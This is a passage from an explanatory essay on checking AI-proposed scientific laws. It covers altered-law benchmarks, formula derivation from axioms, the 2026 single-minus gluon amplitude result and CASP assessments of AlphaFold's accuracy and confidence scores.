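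NewtonBench addresses the objection by changing the laws. Zheng and colleagues took 12 textbook laws, each from a different area of physics, and altered their exponents and operations to produce 108 laws that appear in no textbook. Newton's law of gravitation, with a force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, became $m_1m_2/r^{1.5}$ at the easy level, $(m_1m_2)^2/r^{1.5}$ at the medium level and $(m_1+m_2)^2/r^{1.5}$ at the hard level. Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the model chooses the inputs and reads off the result. In the others, the law is one part of a larger system. To find an altered law for the speed of sound, for example, the model can only time an echo from a wall and must calculate the speed from that. The model gets up to ten rounds of experiments, with at most 20 measurements in each.

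Without data, every model scored zero on these laws. When allowed to experiment, the best of the eleven models, GPT-5, recovered the correct form in 73% of tasks. Its score ranged from 92% for easy laws in the simplest setting to 30% for hard laws in the most complex one. The marking was so strict that an exponent of 2.02 counted as wrong if the true one was 2. Models newer than these 2025 ones would presumably do better, but two findings about how the tested models failed are still useful.

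When Zheng and colleagues added random errors to the measurements given to GPT-5 mini, even the smallest amount they tried, 0.0001, cut its accuracy by 13–15%. As they increased the noise a thousandfold, the model recovered fewer and fewer of the laws, but the prediction error of its formulas stayed fairly stable, so someone who checked only the predictions would have noticed little change.

Models also submitted textbook laws that their own data contradicted. In one task, GPT-4.1 measured the force between two masses at distances of 4 and 8 and got $3.34\times10^{-5}$ and $1.18\times10^{-5}$. Doubling the distance had divided the force by 2.83, which is $2^{1.5}$, whereas an inverse-square law would have divided it by 4. The model submitted the inverse-square law anyway. With a tool for running code, it found the exponent of 1.5. In a task on heat, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the code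 tool. It found the altered law by hand, but with the tool it tested a few simple formulas, saw that all of them failed, and submitted the textbook law, which its data had already ruled out.

Altering the laws, however, makes some of the usual checks on a formula useless or misleading. NewtonBench keeps the units consistent by changing the units of the constant in each law, so checking units can no longer rule anything out. One of its easy gravitational laws makes the force depend on only one of the two masses. In the real world, that would conflict with Newton's third law, by which two bodies pull on each other equally hard. A physicist would reject the formula at once, although it is the correct answer in this test. NewtonBench therefore measures how well a model can learn from data when its knowledge of physics is misleading, whereas a real proposal should agree with most of what physicists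 already know.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the alterations plausible. They collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. For each, they added new structure to a published formula, such as an extra term for how earthquake shaking fades with distance, and built a simulator that produces data with realistic noise. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of the problems, the best result among 14 models.

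They also checked which of the published formulas each model could write down from a list of the variables alone. All 14 models knew 11 of the formulas, and none knew 46. Memory helped the models find the published part of the hidden law. They found it 92% of the time when all of them knew the formula and 61% of the time when none did. Memory made no visible difference to how often they found the whole law, which averaged 12–13% in both groups. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a material, every model found the familiar part but none found the rest.

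This largely answers the objection about memory, since a model cannot recall a term that someone has just invented. It can still recall the rest of the law, including which variables matter and the general shape of the formula. For an effect that no one understands, it may have nothing similar to recall.

### Good predictions from wrong laws

DiscoverPhysics, by Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model can work out the laws of 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. In one, a force periodically switches between attraction and repulsion. Another contains invisible particles, and a third has an extra dimension. In up to 16 rounds, the model releases test particles, chooses when to measure them, and studies their paths. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. The model passes if the program predicts the paths of new particles with a normalized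 error below 10% and another language model, using a marking guide written by experts, gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10.

The strongest model on this test, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds in a single attempt and half of them in five attempts. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions, with a typical error about a fifth as large, but passed only 36% of the worlds in five attempts. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then refines its constants instead of reconsidering the law itself. The evidence for this is thin, since the difference between the two models' average explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, is within the margin of error, and the grading model belongs to the same family as Opus.

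In one run, the model Qwen3.5 studied a world where the force weakens with distance more slowly than under an inverse-square law. It submitted an inverse-square law with a fitted constant, and its predictions for new particles easily passed. The mistake became clear only when its explanation was compared with a marking guide that stated the true law. The predictions had not exposed it, just as tests on slow bodies do not expose the error in Newton's formula for kinetic energy.

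Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake in the world where the force reverses. In one run it followed the particles for a long time, noticed that their speeds oscillated, and found the law. In another run, which differed only in the model's random choices, it guessed from the early motion that the force falls off as $1/r$. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, in which the reversal was too small to see. Each round agreed with the guess, and the model submitted it with confidence. Someone reading the log of that run would see several successful tests, all in the range where the wrong law works.

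### The orbit study

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law behind them. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score.

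Kepler could predict orbits too, but Newton's theory also gives the force on a planet. So Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further, on examples of the true force, and had it predict the force elsewhere. If it had already been using something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then used PySR to find a formula for the forces that the model predicted, and repeated this on five samples of solar systems. The true force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. PySR returned a different formula for each sample, among them

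$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F\propto\sin\left(r+8569.2+\tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. Together, the five suggest that the model's forces followed no single simple law. They are not evidence that the model had learned five different laws, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for data with no pattern. The method was not at fault, because when Vafa and colleagues gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

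Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their model started with no information about which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the model could use. When it had only the last two positions, it worked in effect like Newton, and they could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost perfectly. When it had 100 positions, it worked in effect like Kepler, and they could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well.

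The Keplerian model predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out the noise. Anyone who ranked the two models by accuracy on orbits would have preferred the one without Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that only Newtonian models would cope with situations unlike their training data.

Their repair also depended on knowing the answer. They tried two positions because Newton's equation needs only two, and they searched the model's activity for the force because they knew it mattered. They acknowledge that such a search requires knowing what to look for. With an unknown law, physicists would not know how much of the past to give the model or which quantity to search for inside it.

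### From a success rate to a new law

These tests measure how often a method recovers a hidden law, and that rate can replace a guess about the starting odds that a proposed law is correct. If the imagined superconductor formula came from a system that gets 42% of comparable problems right, its odds would start at about 7 to 10 instead of 1 to 100. A risky prediction that came true and multiplied the odds by 50 would raise them to about 36 to 1.

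The calculation assumes that the test problems are comparable to the new one. In most of these tests, someone has already chosen the relevant variables, and a compact law exists because the designers put it there. Nobody knows whether the transition temperature of a superconductor depends on just three measurable properties, or whether any short formula describes it. A system that does well on every benchmark could still have a success rate close to zero on such a problem.

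A success rate also describes the system rather than any one of its formulas. GPT-6 returned a working formula in 98% of its runs on the benchmark by Huang, Liu and colleagues, far more often than it found the complete law, so getting an answer from it is little evidence that the answer is right. A good fit to the data is little evidence either. The second half of the benchmark uses real data with no hidden law, and models try to improve on published formulas. Models that fit the real data well also tended to recover more of the hidden laws, with a correlation of 0.83. But across problems within GPT-6's own results, the correlation was 0.06, so how well its formula fit the real data on a given problem gave almost no indication of how much of the law it would recover in the altered version of that problem.

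Real data come with no known answer, so Huang, Liu and colleagues checked the formulas against scientific requirements taken from the literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one also did better on these requirements only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. In a problem from nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. Such checks can catch a formula that contradicts established knowledge, but they can't show that one is correct, and they might penalize a true law that overturns something in the literature.

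Models were also poor at choosing among their own proposals. When GPT-5.4 mini chose one of five formulas it had produced, 60% of the time it rejected another that was at least as good on both fit and validity and better on one of them. A physicist who receives only the final formula may therefore miss a better one that the system had already found, which is another reason to ask for the full search log.

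The most informative test for the superconductor group would resemble their own problem as closely as possible. They could take the real list of materials, replace the measured temperatures with ones calculated from an invented law, add realistic noise, and run the whole system on the result. After doing this with a few hundred invented laws, they would know how often the system finds a law of that kind from data of that quality, and how often it reports a wrong one with equal confidence. They could also see which laws it confuses with one another, and measure materials for which those laws predict different temperatures. But they can only use laws they can write down, so if superconductivity depends on a concept that nobody has thought of yet, none of the invented laws will contain it.

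## Deriving a proposed formula from accepted theory

There is no known answer to check a new phenomenon's formula against, but physicists can check whether the formula follows from theories they already trust. If it does, it is as reliable as those theories, however the machine found it. Any valid derivation would show this, so the superconductor group could leave the thousand pages unread and look for a shorter derivation, or have another program look for one.

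### Kepler's third law from five assumptions

Kepler found his third law in data, but it also follows from Newton's theory of gravitation, and for circular orbits the derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ circle their common center of mass at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$, so that the distance between them is $d=d_1+d_2$. By the definition of the center of mass, $m_1d_1=m_2d_2$, which gives $d_2=m_1d/(m_1+m_2)$. To stay on its circle, the second body needs a force of $m_2d_2\omega^2$, where $\omega=2\pi/p$ and $p$ is the time an orbit takes. Gravity supplies a force of $Gm_1m_2/d^2$. Setting the two equal and substituting for $d_2$ and $\omega$ gives

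$$p^2=\frac{4\pi^2d^3}{G(m_1+m_2)}.$$

A program can reach the same result by algebra alone if someone first writes each assumption as a polynomial equal to zero. A polynomial contains only sums and products of variables and constants, so any fractions and square roots have to be cleared. *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) uses the five polynomials below, with time in units that remove the factor of $2\pi$.

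| Assumption | Polynomial that equals zero | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Law of gravitation | $(d_1+d_2)^2F_g-Gm_1m_2$ | $-p^2$ |
| Force needed for circular motion | $F_c-m_2d_2\omega^2$ | $p^2(d_1+d_2)^2$ |
| Gravity supplies that force | $F_g-F_c$ | $p^2(d_1+d_2)^2$ |
| Angular speed and period | $\omega p-1$ | $m_2d_2(\omega p+1)(d_1+d_2)^2$ |
| Center of mass | $m_1d_1-m_2d_2$ | $-d_2^2$ |

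If one multiplies each polynomial by its multiplier and adds up the results, the forces and $\omega$ cancel, leaving

$$Gm_1m_2p^2-d_1d_2\left(m_2d_1+m_1d_2+2m_2d_2\right).$$

Every polynomial in the table equals zero, so this sum does too, which gives Kepler's law in another form. The multipliers are a certificate that the law follows from the assumptions. Finding them can be hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying out. Doing so reveals a sign error in the paper, which prints the third multiplier with a minus sign that would be right for $F_c-F_g$ but not for $F_g-F_c$.

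A program can find the multipliers by limiting how high their powers can go and treating their coefficients as unknowns. Matching the terms on both sides then gives a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly. If the equations have no solution, a derivation may still exist with higher powers, so the program can raise the limit and try again.

A certificate is less helpful for understanding the law. It shows which assumptions the law depends on, since an assumption the derivation does not use has a multiplier of zero. But few people would learn from the right-hand column why distant planets take longer to orbit.

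### Formulas from data, tested against theory

*AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of the same name that uses symbolic regression to find formulas that fit the data. The system then passes these formulas to a theorem prover, a program that searches for a logical proof that a formula follows from the axioms.

In the test on Kepler's law, none of the formulas passed. From data on the solar system, the program produced $p=\sqrt{0.1319\,d^3}$, which is within 0.7% of every measurement but leaves out the masses. The Sun is so much heavier than the planets that the total mass hardly varies. From data on pairs of stars, whose masses do vary, the program produced

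$$p=\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{0.9967\,m_1+m_2}},$$

where the correct formula has 1 instead of 0.9967. A strict test rejects this too, and would reject almost anything with constants fitted to noisy data.

Cornelio and colleagues therefore also measured how far each formula was from the one the axioms imply. Of three candidates for the pairs of stars, the formula above fit the data worst, with errors of up to 0.53%, compared with 0.15% for the best. But it was the closest to the theory, within 0.08% at every data point. The other two were long expressions that had partly fitted the noise.

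This comparison can also extend beyond the data. According to special relativity, a moving clock runs slow by a factor of $\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. AI-Descartes did not recover this formula from measurements of slow-moving atomic clocks, but one of its candidates made the slowdown proportional to $v^2$. Those measurements could not have established how accurate this approximation is at high speeds. From the axioms of relativity, however, the system could show that the approximation stays within 2% of the correct value up to 100,000 kilometers per second, a third of the speed of light.

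The third test was on Langmuir's equation, which describes how gas molecules stick to a surface. Of 14 candidate formulas from two data sets, the prover proved two, rejected three and ran out of time on nine. Two of those nine were equivalent to a known version of the equation for materials with two kinds of site where molecules can attach, so running out of time is not evidence against a formula. One of the two proved formulas missed a measurement by 51%. Its derivation was valid, but its assumptions were wrong, as with the Rayleigh–Jeans law. The axioms allowed only one kind of site, and that material apparently has two.

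AI-Hilbert uses the axioms during the search instead of afterwards. It looks for a polynomial with both a small error on the data and a small distance from what the axioms imply (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023, *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*). In a toy problem, the hidden law is $x=y$ and the axioms are $x^2+y^2=2$ and $y=x^3$. With the axioms and a preference for simple formulas, the program found the law from a single data point. Without the preference it needed two points, and without the axioms it needed four.

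When the axioms were complete, AI-Hilbert derived formulas without data for the speed of a fluid flowing through a pipe and the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves. But people had chosen the relevant axioms, and for the pipe they had also assumed that the speed is a quadratic function of the distance from the center.

The restriction to polynomials is a more serious limit. In the standard theory of superconductivity, which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957, the formula for the transition temperature contains an exponential, $e^{-1/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the electrons attract one another. The superconductor group could not even state that formula as a polynomial equation without approximating it.

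### Looking for the missing assumption

A formula may also fail the test because the list of axioms is incomplete. AI-Noether, the system by Srivastava and colleagues, takes the known axioms and a formula they do not imply, and searches for an extra axiom that would make the formula derivable.

Suppose that physicists know Kepler's law and every assumption in the table except the law of gravitation. The remaining assumptions imply that $m_2d_2=F_gp^2$. They also let one write Kepler's law as $Gm_1m_2p^2=m_2d_2(d_1+d_2)^2$. Substituting the first equation into the second and collecting terms gives

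$$p^2\left(Gm_1m_2-F_g(d_1+d_2)^2\right)=0.$$

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, and the period $p$ cannot be zero. The expression in brackets must therefore be zero, which gives Newton's law of gravitation. AI-Noether automates this step. It combines the known axioms with the formula, splits the solutions into families that cannot be split further, and tests whether any equation that defines a family would complete the derivation. In this example it found four families. Three were degenerate cases with masses of zero and no force. The equations defining the fourth included the law of gravitation, which was the only equation that passed the test.

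In 47 tests on eight physical problems, each with one axiom removed, the program recovered the missing axiom 45 times, usually within seconds. It sometimes returned other candidates too, which a physicist has to discard. For example, when the missing axiom was $\omega p=1$, it also returned $\omega p=-1$, which works equally well in the algebra because Kepler's law contains only $p^2$. With two or three axioms missing, the program succeeded in only 37 of 100 tests, which is discouraging for new physics, where nobody knows how many assumptions are missing.

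### Checks that do not need a derivation

Most new formulas in physics are too complicated for these programs, so physicists rely on partial checks. They test whether a formula for a collision conserves energy and momentum, or whether it gives a known result in a simple special case. These checks can rule a formula out but cannot show that it is right, and the same is true of Oppenheim's three checks on theories of quantum gravity.

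A recursion relation can do more. It gives the answer for a problem of one size in terms of the answers for smaller sizes. For example, if $S_n$ is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, then $S_n=S_{n-1}+n$. Suppose someone looks at a few cases and guesses that $S_n=n(n+1)/2$. The guess is right for $n=1$, and

$$\frac{(n-1)n}{2}+n=\frac{n(n+1)}{2},$$

so it is right for every $n$. Nobody has to know where the guess came from.

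### The gluon formula of February 2026

Physicists used such a recursion to check a formula that an AI model had guessed. The formula gives a scattering amplitude for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The amplitude is a number whose squared size determines how likely a process is. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on how it spins relative to its direction of motion. Textbook arguments indicate that if exactly one gluon has negative helicity, the amplitude is zero at tree level, the simplest level of approximation.

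*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap in the argument that these amplitudes are zero. A calculation with $n$ gluons contains $n$ polarization vectors. One can normally choose these vectors so that the products between them are all zero, and then each vector can contribute only by pairing with a momentum. The calculation supplies at most $n-2$ momenta, so the amplitude is zero. But this choice involves dividing by a quantity that becomes zero when the momenta line up in a special way, which the paper calls half-collinear. The argument fails there, and the amplitude can be nonzero.

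This happens only in a mathematical spacetime with two time and two space dimensions, or if the momenta are complex numbers. No collider can test the result directly, so confidence in it has to come from mathematics.

The physicists had calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression already had 32 terms. They could not simplify it. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which they tried in the spring of 2025, "just fumbled", as Andrew Strominger of Harvard said in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro did better. For the case in which one negative gluon decays into positive ones, it reduced the six-gluon expression to a product of four brackets. It then spotted a pattern across the smaller cases and proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

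$$A_{1\cdots n}=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\left(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\right).$$

Each $\mathrm{sg}$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The first $\mathrm{sg}$ in each bracket compares the momenta of two neighboring gluons, and the second compares the momentum of gluon 1 with the combined momentum of gluons 2 to $m$. Half of each bracket is therefore $-1$, 0 or 1, and so is the whole amplitude, apart from standard factors that the formula leaves out.

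According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal version of the model then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The proof uses the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds amplitudes from those with fewer particles and is equivalent to the standard method of adding up all the Feynman diagrams. The recursion sums over every way of dividing the gluons into consecutive groups. The proof shows that for this kind of decay, any group of two or more gluons contributes zero. This leaves only the term in which each gluon forms its own group, and rewriting that term gives the formula.

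The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand and confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion. They also checked it against Weinberg's soft theorem, which requires that as the energy of one gluon approaches zero, the amplitude becomes the amplitude for the other gluons multiplied by a known factor. If the last gluon is the one losing energy, momentum conservation makes half of the final bracket equal to the required factor, $\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}_{n-1,n}+\mathrm{sg}_{n,1})$, and the other brackets make up the formula for $n-1$ gluons. The formula also passed several tests based on relations between amplitudes with the gluons in different orders.

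Later work supports the result. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) reproduces examples of it by setting up the calculation differently. In a follow-up paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar formula for gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity, using two methods. One started from a symmetry of gravity and needed extra assumptions, and the other used a Berends–Giele recursion. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence for those assumptions in the cases the formula covers.

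Alexandru Lupsasca, a co-author who works at OpenAI, told the Harvard Gazette that the gluon formula was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, gives more of the credit to people. In its account, the physicists chose the problem and the special alignment, drawing on work from the early 2000s, while the model simplified the expressions and guessed the pattern.

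This case was easy to verify. Nobody doubted the underlying theory, which already determined the answer, and the formula was short enough to test by hand. The physicists could also follow the proof, though they write that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory remains to be understood.

### When a true law contradicts accepted theory

Anyone who had treated the textbook result as an axiom would have rejected the gluon formula. The theory was sound, but physicists had drawn too broad a conclusion from it. If the theory itself is wrong, even a correct derivation from it can lead people to reject a true law.

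Cornelio and colleagues tried this with time dilation. They replaced the axiom that light always travels at speed $c$ with a Newtonian one, in which light sent out sideways from a moving object travels at $\sqrt{c^2+v^2}$. The theorem prover confirmed that the new axioms do not contradict one another. They imply that moving clocks keep normal time, so a physicist who trusted them could have validly deduced that time dilation does not occur. But none of the formulas that AI-Descartes had fitted to the clock measurements was compatible with these axioms. When a proposed law conflicts with accepted theory, at least one of them is wrong, and scientists need measurements to find out which.

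AI-Noether can help locate the conflict. Srivastava and colleagues gave it the formula for time dilation, four correct axioms and the Newtonian one. The program detected a contradiction and removed each axiom in turn. Only removing the Newtonian axiom resolved the contradiction, and the program then proposed the constant speed of light as a replacement. However, in this test the formula was correct and only one axiom was wrong, which physicists would not know in a real dispute.

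*The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, and that quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. A program that started from everything physicists accept could certify both a law and its opposite, because any statement follows from contradictory axioms.

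A common reply is that a new law can contradict an old theory but must still agree with it wherever experiments have confirmed it. Time dilation does. If $f_0$ is the frequency of a clock at rest and $f$ that of the same clock in motion, then

$$f_0^2-f^2=f_0^2\,\frac{v^2}{c^2}.$$

When $v$ is much smaller than $c$, the right-hand side is close to zero and the two frequencies are almost equal, as in Newton's physics. At the speed of an airliner, about 250 meters per second, the moving clock loses one second in roughly 90,000 years. No clock in Newton's time could have revealed the difference.

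It seems fair to require that a new law reduce to the old theory under the conditions where that theory was tested, since the new law must fit the same measurements. A law that fails this test is almost certainly wrong, but passing is weak evidence because many false laws have the same limit. For example, $f=f_0(1-v^2/c^2)$ also reduces to Newton's result at low speeds, although it makes a moving clock's slowdown about twice too large. The test is also hard to apply to a theory with unfamiliar concepts, because someone must first work out which of its quantities correspond to ordinary ones such as speed and mass.

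The imagined superconductor formula avoids that last difficulty because it uses only measurable properties. For simple metals such as mercury, physicists can compare it with the theory of Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer. That theory explains why heavier isotopes of mercury become superconducting at slightly lower temperatures, and a formula that covers mercury should reproduce this effect. But physicists have no agreed theory for the cuprates, copper-based materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures.

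## Protein structures: blind prediction and its gaps

When physicists cannot derive a formula from an agreed theory, as with the cuprates, they have to judge it by its predictions. Biologists have judged models of protein structure this way since the 1990s. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The laws of physics presumably fix that shape, but nobody can work it out from them for a typical protein. AlphaFold 2, a neural network that Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, through a calculation nobody can follow. Predictions now exist for about 200 million proteins. Biologists know how far to trust them from long-running public blind tests, probably the most developed system for deciding when to believe an opaque scientific model.

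### How CASP works

Determining a protein's structure in the laboratory is slow, so at any time many laboratories have structures that are nearly finished but unpublished. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has used such structures to test predictions every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organizers which structures they are about to finish, and the organizers publish only the amino acid sequences. Research groups submit predicted structures by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental ones.

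CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the categories they judge. CASP's call for structures requires laboratories to keep their data out of papers, preprints and conference materials until teams have submitted their predictions. Because no model can have memorized an unpublished structure, CASP avoids the main weakness of tests on textbook laws.

The usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and finds what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a meter, and the bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is about 84. Assessors may add their own measures, but where possible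 they also use those from earlier rounds to show whether the field has improved.

### Results since 2020

AlphaFold 2 first competed in CASP14, in 2020. The median score for the best prediction of each protein rose above 90, and many predictions were about as accurate as experiments. The newest round with published results is CASP16, held in 2024, in which 110 groups submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report almost no further improvement for single proteins. They think that most of these predictions now differ from the experimental structures by no more than the experiments' own uncertainty. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one prediction got the overall fold right for every target.

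Outside single proteins, the results were much less even:

| Task in CASP16 | Result |
|---|---|
| Complexes of several proteins | Best predictions score about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between the proteins |
| Antibodies and similar molecules bound to their targets | Even the standout group did poorly on three of eight |
| RNA | Nearly all predictions poor unless a related structure was known |
| Position of a small molecule on a protein | AlphaFold 3 within about 1 Å in half the cases, with many large misses |
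| Strength of that molecule's binding | About 71% of pairs ranked correctly, against 50% by chance |
| Proteins and other molecules with several distinct shapes | One previously unknown shape predicted accurately, among ten targets |

Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that the failure on RNA is mainly due to a shortage of examples to learn from. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Predictions of binding strength did not improve when the organizers gave the groups the experimental structures, so errors in the predicted structures were not the main problem.

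The experimental structures were not perfect either. An assessor compared them and the predictions with the raw microscope data, and was able to suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures. Chandra and colleagues' experts also made errors in their solutions to physics problems. In protein work, though, people can return to the raw data to settle who was right.

Results for CASP17 began to appear when its conference opened on November 30, 2026. That day, Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had taken several first places, including one for antibody-type complexes. The team's software runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their structures. These rankings do not measure how accurate the winning predictions were. Average scores from this round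 will also be hard to compare with earlier ones, because CASP's rule of thumb this time was that a protein AlphaFold 3 can already model well is probably too easy to include.

### How AlphaFold estimates its own errors

A contest score describes a method's average performance, but a biologist usually wants to know about one protein, and often about one part of it. For almost every small molecule in CASP16, at least one group made an accurate prediction, but most methods produced a substantial number of poor ones. To use the accurate predictions, a biologist needs a way to tell them from the poor ones.

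AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This score estimates the amino acid's LDDT, which measures how well a predicted structure matches the true one. LDDT is the share of distances between an amino acid and its neighbors that match the true distances to within a set tolerance, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. Biologists treat a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence and one below 70 as low.

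Because pLDDT covers only each amino acid's immediate surroundings, AlphaFold also reports a predicted aligned error for every pair of amino acids. For amino acids A and B, this is the estimated distance between B's predicted and true positions when the two structures are lined up at A. In a protein with two rigid parts joined by a flexible link, both parts can have a high pLDDT while the predicted aligned error between them is large. A biologist can then rely on the shape of each part but not on the angle between them.

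In its own tests, DeepMind found a correlation of 0.76 between pLDDT and the true score, with no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate. The CASP16 organizers tested the scores by giving groups about 8,040 candidate structures for each of many targets. The candidate with AlphaFold 2's highest confidence typically scored about 0.02 below the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1. Candidates chosen by the best methods from outside groups scored about 0.05 below it.

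A system can predict structures well without being able to judge which of its predictions are accurate. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), general-purpose coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases, but chose among their own attempts barely better than chance. AlphaFold's developers trained it to estimate its errors, using thousands of proteins whose structures were known.

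Scientists can also use known structures to convert a confidence score into a probability. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) did this for the places where two proteins touch, in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*. Using a standard statistical method, they checked how often past predictions with a given score were good enough, then fitted a curve that never falls as the score rises. After this adjustment, about 80% of the predictions given a probability of 80% passed the chosen quality threshold. Scientists could not make a similar adjustment for a system that has proposed only one law.

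### Predictions compared with the raw data

A published protein structure is itself an interpretation. In X-ray crystallography, researchers scatter X-rays off a crystal of the protein, calculate a density map that shows where the electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms into the map. After AlphaFold 2's success, some scientists suggested that where a prediction and a published model disagreed, the prediction might be better.

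In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold predictions and published models with 102 high-quality maps of recently determined structures. They calculated the maps without using the published models but started from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias would probably have favored AlphaFold. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published models. Smoothly bending each prediction to fit the published model's overall shape raised the average correlation to 0.67, so a little over a third of the gap came from large-scale distortion and the rest from errors in detail.

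Proteins are flexible, so some disagreement is unavoidable. To measure how much, Terwilliger and colleagues also compared 926 pairs of structures of the same protein in two different kinds of crystal. The table shows how far amino acids were from their positions in the published model, and the last row covers these pairs.

| AlphaFold's confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Share more than 2 Å off |
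|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence scores rank the errors correctly, which is a great help, but one in ten amino acids with very high confidence was more than 2 Å out of place, a distance longer than a chemical bond. Some of these errors are less serious than they look, because the table compares positions after aligning the two whole structures. If AlphaFold predicts a section correctly but at the wrong angle, every amino acid in it can count as an error, although pLDDT was never meant to detect wrong angles.

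The side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another, also had errors that an angle cannot explain. Among those that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence, 7% clearly contradicted the density map, compared with 2% for the pairs of crystals. The rate was also 7% (53 of 733) for amino acids that researchers had singled out in their papers. These amino acids typically matter for the protein's function, and someone designing a drug may depend on their atoms.

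Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that a prediction is a very useful hypothesis, which experiments still have to confirm in detail. Crystallographers already use predictions this way. Their detectors record the strength of the scattered X-rays but not the timing of the waves, known as the phase, which they need to calculate a map. A sufficiently accurate guess at the structure lets them recover the phase. *AlphaFold two years on* describes many cases where an AlphaFold prediction served as that guess, including some where every known structure had failed. Each success also tests the prediction, since a badly wrong guess would rarely lead to a map that fits the data.

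### An unpublished answer can still resemble an old one

A sealed contest prevents models from copying the answer, but a new protein may have close relatives in the Protein Data Bank, and a model can then do well by relying on the similarity. This matters especially for co-folding models like AlphaFold 3, which predict the structure of a protein together with whatever is attached to it, such as a drug molecule. On a common benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecule within 2 Å of its true position in 80.5% of cases. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* notes this result but raises the concern that models had seen similar cases in training.

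CASP16 did not settle this, because its sets of small molecules came mostly from drug companies refining compounds for well-known proteins, and only one target in that category was new. Unfamiliar binding sites are scarce even among structures newer than the models' training data. *zPocket* (2026) reports that its test set contained so few truly novel sites that the average score mainly reflected sites that closely resemble known ones.

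### Altering the binding site

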